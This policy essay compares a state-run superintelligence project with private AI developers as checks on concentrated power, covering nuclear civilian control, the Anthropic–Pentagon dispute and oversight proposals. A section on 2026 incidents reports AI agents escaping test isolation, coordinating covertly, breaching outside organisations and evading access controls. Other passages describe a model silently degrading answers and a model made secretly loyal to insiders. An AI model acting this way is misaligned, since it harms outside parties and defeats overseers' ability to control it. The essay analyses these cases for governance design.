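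Civilians quickly took control of the atomic bomb. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman barred the military from dropping another one without his express permission. The War Department then backed a bill that would have kept a large role for the armed forces, and many of the Manhattan Project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members and the Senate confirmed them. A joint congressional committee supervised the Commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Army handed over its laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947, less than 18 months after the first test.

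Congress took a decisive weapon away from the organisation that had built it. This is encouraging for supporters of a government project, but the transfer worked because the Army's officers obeyed the law. The dependence argument concerns a ruler who no longer needs such officers.

Civilian control of nuclear weapons also left one person in control of their use. The president can order a launch without the agreement of Congress, the courts or the cabinet. According to DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, a congressional committee considered limits on this authority in November 2017, for the first time in more than forty years, but could not agree on any. War on the Rocks lists the remaining safeguards as impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment and officers' refusal to carry out an illegal order. Only a refusal could work within minutes. A retired general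 who had commanded the country's nuclear forces told the 2017 hearing that officers could refuse an illegal order, but admitted that he didn't know what would happen next. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

Secrecy also weakened oversight. The 1946 Act put almost all information about the design of nuclear weapons in a special category of secrets. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, small groups of military, scientific and bureaucratic experts make everyday nuclear policy in every country that has the weapons, with little involvement from parliaments, courts or citizens. Secrecy could also hide crimes against citizens. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, most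 or all of them without informed consent. The Commission knew of the experiments and kept the records secret, partly to avoid lawsuits. The full story did not become public until the 1990s.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry goes further, arguing in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) that the bomb largely undermined the separation of powers. She notes that Congress has not formally declared war since its invention. But presidents also sent troops into action without a declaration before 1945, and Congress voted to authorise the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. A reviewer of Garry Wills's *Bomb Power*, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), doubts that abolishing nuclear weapons would end excessive secrecy or make Congress more responsible, since governments adopted similar practices to fight terrorism. The bomb probably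 worsened an existing tendency rather than creating it.

Some of the damage nuclear weapons did to democracy came from strategy rather than from the weapons themselves. van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* makes this distinction, though it concludes that no nuclear strategy is sufficiently compatible with democracy. A president has to decide within minutes only if the country plans to launch its missiles before an enemy's arrive. A country content to retaliate later could take more time and consult more people. Likewise, a government determined to win a race to superintelligence would accept more secrecy and personal control than one that could move more slowly. Doyle's *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism* describes the dilemma of a nuclear-armed democracy, which has to break parts of its constitution to protect constitutional government.

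The most important difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is that nuclear weapons are no help in governing. A president can't use them to read opponents' messages, collect taxes, prepare prosecutions or persuade voters. When the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his White House conversations in July 1974, he had sole authority over thousands of nuclear warheads. They were no use to him, and he resigned 16 days later.

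Superintelligence could do the governing work that now requires many people's cooperation. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The United States would need between five and six million people to watch its population at the same ratio. With AI that could read messages, compare records and question suspects, the same surveillance might require only a small fraction of that number. AI could also persuade people individually and run offices whose staff might otherwise resign in protest. These uses of AI would be harder to notice than a nuclear explosion, because people whose tax returns get extra attention or whose permits take longer than usual may never find out why.

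The FBI's domestic spying is therefore a better precedent than the bomb. From 1956 to 1971 the bureau ran a secret programme to disrupt political groups, and its targets included Martin Luther King. Burglars exposed it in 1971 by stealing files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sending them to newspapers. A Senate committee investigated in 1975 and new rules followed. Constitutional checks did work, but only after the programme had run for 15 years and the burglary had revealed it. An AI system could run a similar programme with fewer witnesses. It might also leave more detailed records, which would help investigators if a court could make the government hand them over.

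### Seizure and erosion

Davidson, interviewed by Wiblin (2025), distinguishes a military coup, in which plotters turn existing armed forces against the government, from "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. (A private group might also build its own AI-controlled force.) A coup has an identifiable moment when somebody breaks the law, whereas autocratisation is usually gradual, and each step can be legal or at least arguably so. In 2004, for example, Hugo Chávez's allies in Venezuela's legislature passed a law that enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and let them fill the new seats.

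Erosion has been the more common of the two in recent decades. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt found in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments, rather than generals, had caused most democratic breakdowns since the end of the Cold War.

Seizing power quickly and eroding institutions gradually require different kinds of AI. Someone who wanted to seize power quickly would need systems that could overcome an army or make it stand aside, and a monopoly would help greatly because nobody else could respond with similar systems. Erosion requires only AI good enough to replace officials. A government could buy that AI even if five companies competed to sell it, and could present each purchase as a way to save money. One agency might use it to review benefit claims, and another to choose whom to investigate. Each agency would then have fewer people who might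 object to an improper order.

Private development protects better against a seizure of power than against the erosion of liberal institutions. A competing developer might expose a plot or help to resist one, but it cannot stop a government from replacing staff with software that another company will sell. For someone worried mainly about erosion, how public agencies use AI matters more than who builds superintelligence.

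Weakening the state is also risky. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", where freedom survives between a state that overwhelms society and a state too weak to enforce the law. AGI could push a country out of this corridor by expanding state surveillance, or by making private groups stronger than the state and eroding the state's legitimacy.

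Erosion of institutions is easier to reverse while elections still work, because a new government can rehire officials and repeal bad laws. A successful seizure of power with loyal AI might be permanent. But erosion can make a seizure easier, because by the time anyone attempted a coup, the officials who might have refused to help would have retired without being replaced.

### What constitutional checks would need

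People who trust constitutional checks, as Aschenbrenner does, can accept much of this and still prefer a government project. *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first project became powerful enough to rule the world, democratic government would suit it better than corporate governance, which nobody designed or tested for political power. But it also argues that a coalition of democracies would be better than a single government, so it only partly supports a US government project.

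They can also point out that Congress and the courts could use AI to search a secret project's records for signs of abuse, much faster than a committee's staff could. An AI with firm instructions to obey the law might even refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened young soldier would. Courts also still restrain the executive in disputes about AI. According to War on the Rocks, courts found that the Pentagon acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

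Those rulings came while the government still depended on people who expected it to obey judges. Constitutional checks on a superintelligence project could work only if the overseers understood what it was doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and their overseers have comparable minds. If the project is far more capable than all its overseers, separate checks can fail at the same time for the same reason.

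Much of a constitution's safety comes from having several checks. Suppose that Congress, the courts, inspectors, the press and the civil service each have a 30% chance of missing an abuse. If they fail independently, all five miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If there is also a 10% chance that the project's AI can deceive all of them at once, the chance of complete failure rises to about 10%, more than 40 times as high, and a sixth check of the same kind would hardly help. To avoid this, the overseers would need AI that the project had not supplied and enough access to test the project's claims for themselves.

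To restrain a superintelligence project, liberal institutions would need a way to enforce their decisions. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Andy Hall writes that constitutions restrain power by making those who abuse it face consequences. He cites the Greek historian Polybius, who attributed the Roman Republic's stability to the ability of its consuls, senate and assemblies to check one another. A court order to shut down a superintelligence project would be an effective check if somebody other than the project's leaders could cut off its electricity or lock them out of its systems. If guards or software under the leaders' control had to carry out the order, the leaders could choose whether to obey it.

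Elections would have to transfer control of the AI as well as the office. On inauguration day, the outgoing president and his appointees would need to lose all access to the system, and the new administration would need a way to check that they had not left it secretly loyal to them.

An AI's duty to refuse illegal orders would protect the public only if a president could not quietly have the AI retrained. If one engineer could change the model alone, a president would need only that engineer's loyalty. Requiring ten people from different institutions to agree to any change would make this harder, because all ten would have to go along with the abuse.

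## Private developers as a check on the state

Overseers who cannot trust a government project's AI need another source of AI, and competing companies are the obvious one. Companies that own frontier AI can also refuse unlawful demands and expose misconduct by officials or by each other. Even companies that aren't public-spirited can do this, provided they own something the government wants and can survive refusing the government.

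American companies have refused such demands before. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case six weeks later because somebody else had found a way into the phone. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked telephone companies for their customers' calling records without a court order. According to press reports in 2006, AT&T agreed, but Qwest refused because its lawyers doubted the request was legal. The public learned of the programme from journalists rather than from Qwest.

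Both companies refused to help, but the FBI still got into the phone and the agency still collected millions of other people's records. How much private companies restrain a government depends on who else can supply what they refuse to provide, and on whether anyone tells the public.

### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) offers the most developed plan for keeping AGI in private hands. Under his "OGI model", one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere can buy shares in them. The host government writes the safety rules and can stop a dangerous product, but it gives up as much as possible of its power to seize the companies. The companies also strengthen their internal controls, and countries can add treaties. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly fits this model, so its supporters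 should mainly resist moves away from it, such as nationalization.

His reasons for resisting nationalization are partly institutional. Courts have protected shareholders' property for centuries, whereas nobody has tested a government body designed for AGI. Private ownership also creates a "dual veto", because the company and the government both keep substantial power over the outcome. A state project run by the security services would remove the company's veto.

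Bostrom also argues that an American state project would leave other countries no option but to compete with it, sabotage it or hope for the best. Under the OGI model, even China could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, which would give it votes and a claim on the profits. Bostrom expects this to make a rival pursue its own projects a little less urgently, but not to give them up.

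He also suggests ways to make seizure harder. For example, nine countries could each use a secret key to send a regular signal to the company's data centres, which would shut down if fewer than four signals arrived. No single country could stop the company, but any six could do so by withholding their signals if Washington tried to take it over. An American president is very unlikely to accept this arrangement for data centres that the armed forces depend on.

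Bostrom argues that private ownership would also be fairer. He puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. An American state project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal say in it. But within the United States, the comparison favours the state. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, according to Bostrom's notes, but have only about 1% of the votes in an election.

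Control of a company can be even more concentrated than its ownership. Bostrom's example includes special shares with 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the company in such shares and everybody else held ordinary shares with one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that voting power should ideally be spread widely, but founders have little reason to spread it.

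He admits several other weaknesses. If AI advances very quickly, ordinary regulation will be too slow, and the government may have to place officials inside the company or set up a task force that meets its managers regularly. That would make the two vetoes less separate. Competing companies would also have less time to make a powerful system safe, because a company that paused could lose the race. The government might also stop companies from selling their best AI, even to Americans.

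Bostrom is neutral between one company and several, but the choice matters a great deal for the balance of power within the United States. A single company with government backing, subsidies and a waiver from competition law would centralize power under private owners, and there would be no competitor with comparable AI to expose it.

Another of his safeguards could easily backfire. He wants politicians and wealthy people to own shares in the company so that they will oppose nationalizing it, but they might also oppose any regulation that reduced the value of their shares, including rules that protect the public from the company.

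In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects state control on economic grounds. He opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He argues that markets reveal what works because many firms try different things, while a government that co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

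The United States has tried government control of a communications network once, when the federal government ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918, raised its charges and handed it back. A year is too short to show much about the effect on innovation, but Thierer's argument also concerns power, because officials who choose which AI applications to support could favour surveillance over tools that protect privacy. The argument is weaker when only about five companies can afford to compete at the frontier of AI.

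### How much protection several companies give

Suppose that a government demands help with something illegal, and each developer has a 30% chance of refusing or exposing it. With one developer, there is a 30% chance that somebody objects. With four that decide independently, the chance is:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

That is a large improvement if one public objection is enough to bring in Congress, the courts or the press. But if officials need only one willing supplier, they fail only when all four developers refuse. The chance of that is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, compared with 30% if there were a single developer. Having more developers makes exposure more likely but makes it harder to withhold the technology. Bostrom recognises this problem when he writes that a rival may fill the gap left by a company with scruples.

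The 76% also depends on independence. Suppose that some shared pressure silences all four companies in a fraction *s* of cases, while each company still objects 30% of the time overall:

chance that somebody objects = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − 0.3 ÷ (1 − s))⁴]

| How often shared pressure silences all four | Chance that somebody objects |
|---|---|
| Never | 76% |
| 25% of cases | 65% |
| 50% of cases | 49% |
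| 70% of cases | 30% |

In the last row, four companies offer no more protection than one. An outsider looking at any single company could not tell which row applied, because that company's record of objecting would be the same in every row.

Officials can put pressure on a developer without contacting it, through the investors and suppliers it shares with other developers. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Microsoft and Nvidia have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the developers also depend on a few suppliers of chips and data centres. Those suppliers want government contracts and export licences, which gives officials leverage over them.

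Contracts and laws can have the same effect more directly. If every government contract contains the same clause and refusing it would ruin a company, every developer will probably accept it. The Pentagon tried something close to this in 2026.

### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in detail, and neither side contests most of its account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Their terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed, for example, offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

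The two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. While the limits were in force, the government gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

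Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as a security risk and the second treats it as essential to security.

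Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Read literally, his statement would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell to the Pentagon. A ban on their business with Anthropic could have closed the company.

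The personnel office obeyed that day by blocking Claude, and within a week the Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had begun removing it. The Pentagon formalised its designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the four-page justification, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive such a designation (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

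OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called that deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, and several technology trade associations filed court briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

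### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case rested mainly on a lack of trust. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but Lin found that the government had gone much further and punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that it had given the company no chance to defend itself first and that the designation had no legal basis.

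The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

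| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Did Anthropic pose that risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish it for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The wider bans are unlawful | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' defence work |

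The appeals court's decision depended on how it read the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that those motives were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

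The majority's reading could apply to every frontier developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. It could also apply to a model that refuses illegal orders, a safeguard that a democracy might well want in military AI. The ruling gives Pentagon officials a strong legal argument for blacklisting such models, though it doesn't require them to.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a group aligned with Trump has urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, Claude is banned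 from Pentagon work but not from the rest of the government.

### Who decides what the military may do

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, and the laws that bind them, should determine how the country fights. A company that makes missiles doesn't choose the targets. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael later testified that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, a commander could have had to wait for an Anthropic executive's permission.

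Joel Thayer makes the same case more moderately in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The appeals judges raised a related worry at a hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). A soldier needs to know that a system will work when he uses it, and a model trained to refuse some tasks might also refuse others that look similar.

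This argument applies more strongly to Anthropic's limit on surveillance than to its limit on autonomous weapons. The weapons limit is partly a technical warning, like any manufacturer's warning against using a product for something it can't do reliably. The surveillance limit is a political judgement that the law allows too much. Congress ought to make that judgement, and a company has no democratic authority to make it instead. But Congress had not acted, and the surveillance limit does more than the weapons limit to protect Americans from their own government.

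The Pentagon is right that a supplier shouldn't control military operations. That is a good reason to buy from another company, as the Pentagon did, but it doesn't justify forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

### What refusal cost

Anthropic remained independent by the test of soft nationalization, because it refused the government on an important decision and survived, and it went on to sell shares to the public in November. The courts made a large difference, since Lin's injunction blocked the wider ban within a month. Officials also still wanted the company's technology. In April, the government was defending its blacklist in court while discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using.

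Refusal was expensive, however. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If the loss is at least $2 billion, it is at least ten times the value of the $200 million contract. A smaller company might have given in, and other developers have seen how much refusal can cost. If fear of being blacklisted reduced each developer's chance of objecting to the next abuse from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one of four developers, deciding independently, would object would fall from 76% to 34%.

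The Pentagon still got advanced AI after the refusal, because OpenAI supplied it. But the refusal made the demand public, and the lawsuits forced the government to hand over emails and memos that would otherwise have remained secret. A government laboratory could not have sued to keep its limits, and its staff would have risked their jobs or prosecution by making such a dispute public. Private ownership did more to expose the Pentagon's demand than to stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted.

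A check that depends on executives' consciences covers only the uses those executives object to. Anthropic's managers chose only two. The company was willing to help with offensive hacking, and nobody outside it could have made it refuse.

### When a company becomes the danger

Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, worries that a handful of firms are starting to govern the technology they build. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be using it to train competing models. The company withdrew the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the assumption that Anthropic was entitled to make it.

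The same power could do much more harm. A company that can secretly weaken its answers for competitors could do the same to a journalist investigating the company or a senator proposing to regulate it. Customers would have trouble proving it. They could compare the answers with a rival model's, but only if another company has a model good enough for the job.

Insiders could also try to seize power outright. A chief executive with a few loyal engineers might keep a company's best model for internal use and have it hack rivals, manipulate markets or find compromising material on politicians. Meanwhile, the company could sell the government a weaker model that secretly obeys the insiders. If the armed forces came to rely on that model, the insiders could disable or redirect those forces in a crisis.

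The state starts out much stronger than such plotters, but the danger grows as it comes to depend on one supplier's AI. Buying from several developers would limit the damage a single secret loyalty could do, and each developer could test the others' models. The Pentagon's ban on Claude reduces its choice of suppliers and slightly weakens this protection.

A company has taken over a state before. In 1765 the English East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000 men, larger than Britain's own. Many members of Parliament held its shares, which is a bad precedent for Bostrom's plan to let politicians invest. Parliament took decades to bring the company under control, and the people of Bengal had no vote. Britain also had its own army throughout, whereas a government that relied on a company's superintelligence might have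 nothing comparable.

Commercial competition adds a danger even when nobody is seeking power, because a company that would lose customers by waiting has a reason to release or use a model before its staff understand it. A government project wouldn't face that commercial pressure, but a president who had promised results before an election could rush it just as much.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several accidents in 2026 suggest that private developers don't reliably control their systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test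 was scored.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, a model wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In September, an OpenAI agent got past the controls on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models.

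A state project might have avoided some of this. It could have run dangerous tests on a network with no physical connection to the internet, and it would have had no product to launch. But both companies thought they had isolated their tests, and a government engineer can configure a test badly too. The American government has also lost control of dangerous tools. In 2017 hackers published some of the National Security Agency's hacking tools, and the WannaCry attackers used one of them to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

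The difference in secrecy is clearer. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later let METR and another outside group investigate, and both published their findings. Victims of a secret government project could also report an attack, but they might never learn who was behind it, and officials could classify any investigation. A US Army laboratory in Utah accidentally sent live anthrax to other laboratories for about a decade before a private laboratory in Maryland noticed in 2015.

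No country is known to have a state-run frontier AI project, so state and private developers can't be compared directly. A well-run state project would probably connect fewer of its systems to the outside world than the companies did, and would probably tell the public less when something went wrong.

### Open models as a counterweight

Konwinski thinks the remedy for concentrated private power is a "research commons" that would give independent scientists the chips and models to work at the frontier. Universities, philanthropists, companies and governments would pay for it. He compares it with the internet, which grew on technical standards that anyone could use without a company's permission. He admits a commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes smaller budgets would push its researchers towards ideas the companies have overlooked.

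Models with published weights already provide part of what he wants. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or secretly make it worse, and a president cannot order a company to cut them off. Outside experts can also examine the weights for hidden behaviour. But nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and criminals can remove its safeguards. Many of the best open models are also Chinese, so an American newspaper or court that relied on them would depend on Chinese developers instead of American ones.

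Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, which is close enough for people to use them to check many of a government's claims unless progress speeds up greatly. If capability doubled every month, a model six months behind would be 1/64 as capable as the leader and of little use against it. Open models are therefore a better counterweight to gradual abuses than to a sudden seizure of power using a superintelligence.

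Open models also weaken one of the protections that private ownership provides. A government that wants to search its citizens' messages can download an open model and run it on its own computers, without any supplier being able to refuse or even knowing about it. Any model good enough to read the messages will do, even if better ones exist.

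## Ways to limit power under either arrangement

A single government project with strong outside checks might concentrate less power than a handful of unregulated companies. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson therefore care more about getting a good version of either arrangement than about which one is chosen. A bad government project would be a monopoly run by a few people with influence in the government, while a good one would make its AI widely available and answer to outside overseers. Similarly, rules for private companies might stop dangerous work or only waste the time of the companies' safety staff.

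Both arrangements depend on competent officials, so a country is likely to get good versions of both or of neither. A government that couldn't write sensible rules for five companies would probably also run a single project badly.

Any proposed limit can be tested by asking what it restricts, who enforces it, and whether it would still work once the developer was more powerful than the enforcer. Most proposals are clear about what they restrict, but few explain how anyone could enforce them against such a developer.

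### A project that only trains and tests

Developers first pre-train a model, mostly by having it predict text, which gives it general ability. They then train it further to make it useful, for example as a coding assistant. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a state project could do only pre-training and safety testing. It would share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

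The project would have no customers to overcharge and no products it could use to influence voters. The companies would compete to serve the public, but none of them could start a race by training a bigger model.

Safety testing makes this division hard to maintain. Testers have to train a model in hacking and give it the necessary tools to find out whether it can attack a power grid, and they have to build an AI researcher to find out whether it can do AI research. The project would therefore own working agents stronger than anything it shared, and inspectors would have to make sure it used them only for approved work. They could compare the project's computer use with its list of experiments, if the project couldn't alter the records.

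Sharing the models also weakens security. If five companies receive the weights, Chinese spies have five more targets, and the country loses much of the benefit of having one project to guard. If the companies instead adapt the models on the project's computers, the weights stay in one place, but the project can watch every company's work and cut off any company it dislikes.

Hadshar and Davidson also mention barring the project from making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Federal agencies already face a similar ban on spending money on domestic propaganda. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Education Department had broken this ban by paying a commentator to promote the president's schools law. The finding came nearly nine months after a newspaper exposed the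 payments, and GAO had no power to punish anyone. An AI that swayed officials through its daily advice would leave much less evidence than a payment.

The ban on making money may be the more useful of these limits, because a project with no income has to ask Congress for funds every year. A project that sold superintelligent services could pay for its own chips and guards.

### Who can give the orders

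Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*) that only the government can provide "a sane chain of command". But the nuclear chain of command restrains only the people who carry out an order. Two officers in a missile launch centre have to turn their keys together, so neither can start a war alone. A superintelligence project that copied this system would be safe from a rogue engineer but would leave the president in sole command.

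To restrain a president, Congress would have to give a veto to someone the president can't dismiss. For example, changing the AI's basic rules could require the consent of the leaders of both parties in Congress. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, limiting where the weapons can operate, and capping the autonomous force that any one person can command. Under such a cap, an officer whose codes worked for only one battalion's drones could not order the whole army's drones to attack the capital.

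A president could ignore these limits unless the weapons physically could not work without the extra approvals. The American rules on autonomous weapons are currently in a Pentagon directive, which the executive branch can withdraw at any time.

### The option to stop

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether the government should run a project but describes in detail how one could be stopped. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. The project would need a supermajority vote of the board before pre-training, before further training, before staff used a finished model for their own research, and before the model received more access to data or systems. The project's technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably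 low.

Between votes, any member of staff could halt a training run, much as any Toyota production worker can stop the line. The request would go to one designated colleague who had no contact with the model, so that the model could not talk that person out of acting. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board the way the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is chosen, with up to five members and no more than three from one party. If the AI board had five members and needed four votes to approve a dangerous step, the president's party could not approve one alone. But the president might be able to change the membership. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body she uses as a model, and Hanson said the president had given no cause.

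The plan also includes a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the project's own research. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a model far beyond today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. It would have no American rival to worry about during a pause, but it would still face political pressure to beat China.

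Her board would do little to protect liberal institutions, and she leaves concentration of power outside her plan's scope. The board would decide whether a model was technically safe, and a model that obeyed a would-be dictator perfectly could pass. She does list an internal coup among the emergencies to prepare for and thinks it may call for a shutdown or military intervention. But the training computers would have no connection to outside networks, so somebody inside would have to shut them down. Military intervention would require forces the plotters did not control.

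### Rules for the leading company

A company that pulled far ahead of its competitors could become as dangerous as a state monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader provide cheap access to models close to its best, so that it could neither hoard them nor charge whatever it liked. They would also make it sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If chips and algorithms together multiply it by about 15 a year, a tenfold gap is worth:

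ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months

The rule would change little today, since the leading American companies are already closer together than the gap it allows. It would matter if one company's AI began to improve itself quickly. If effective computing power grew tenfold in a month, the leader would have to sell a model only a month behind its best. A gap fixed in months would not shrink, and a six-month-old model might be useless as a counterweight by the time the leader had to sell it.

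Even so, a tenfold gap is large. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, nearly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A regulator would also have to measure algorithmic progress inside the company, which would have good reasons to understate it. The regulator would have to set a price too, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by asking for a trillion dollars.

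Governments have made dominant companies share technology before. In 1956 the United States settled an antitrust case against AT&T, which then ran most of the country's telephones, by making it license its existing patents to most companies free of charge. But AT&T, though rich, was never stronger than the government, as a company with superintelligence might be.

A developer can't take back weights it has sold, so under a weight-sharing rule, rivals would keep the weights they had bought even if the leader later defied the law, though those weights would become outdated. Selling weights also gives spies more places to steal them from, so buyers would need good security. Hadshar and Davidson think that such measures, done well, could make the leader very unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, but that it would still be hugely powerful.

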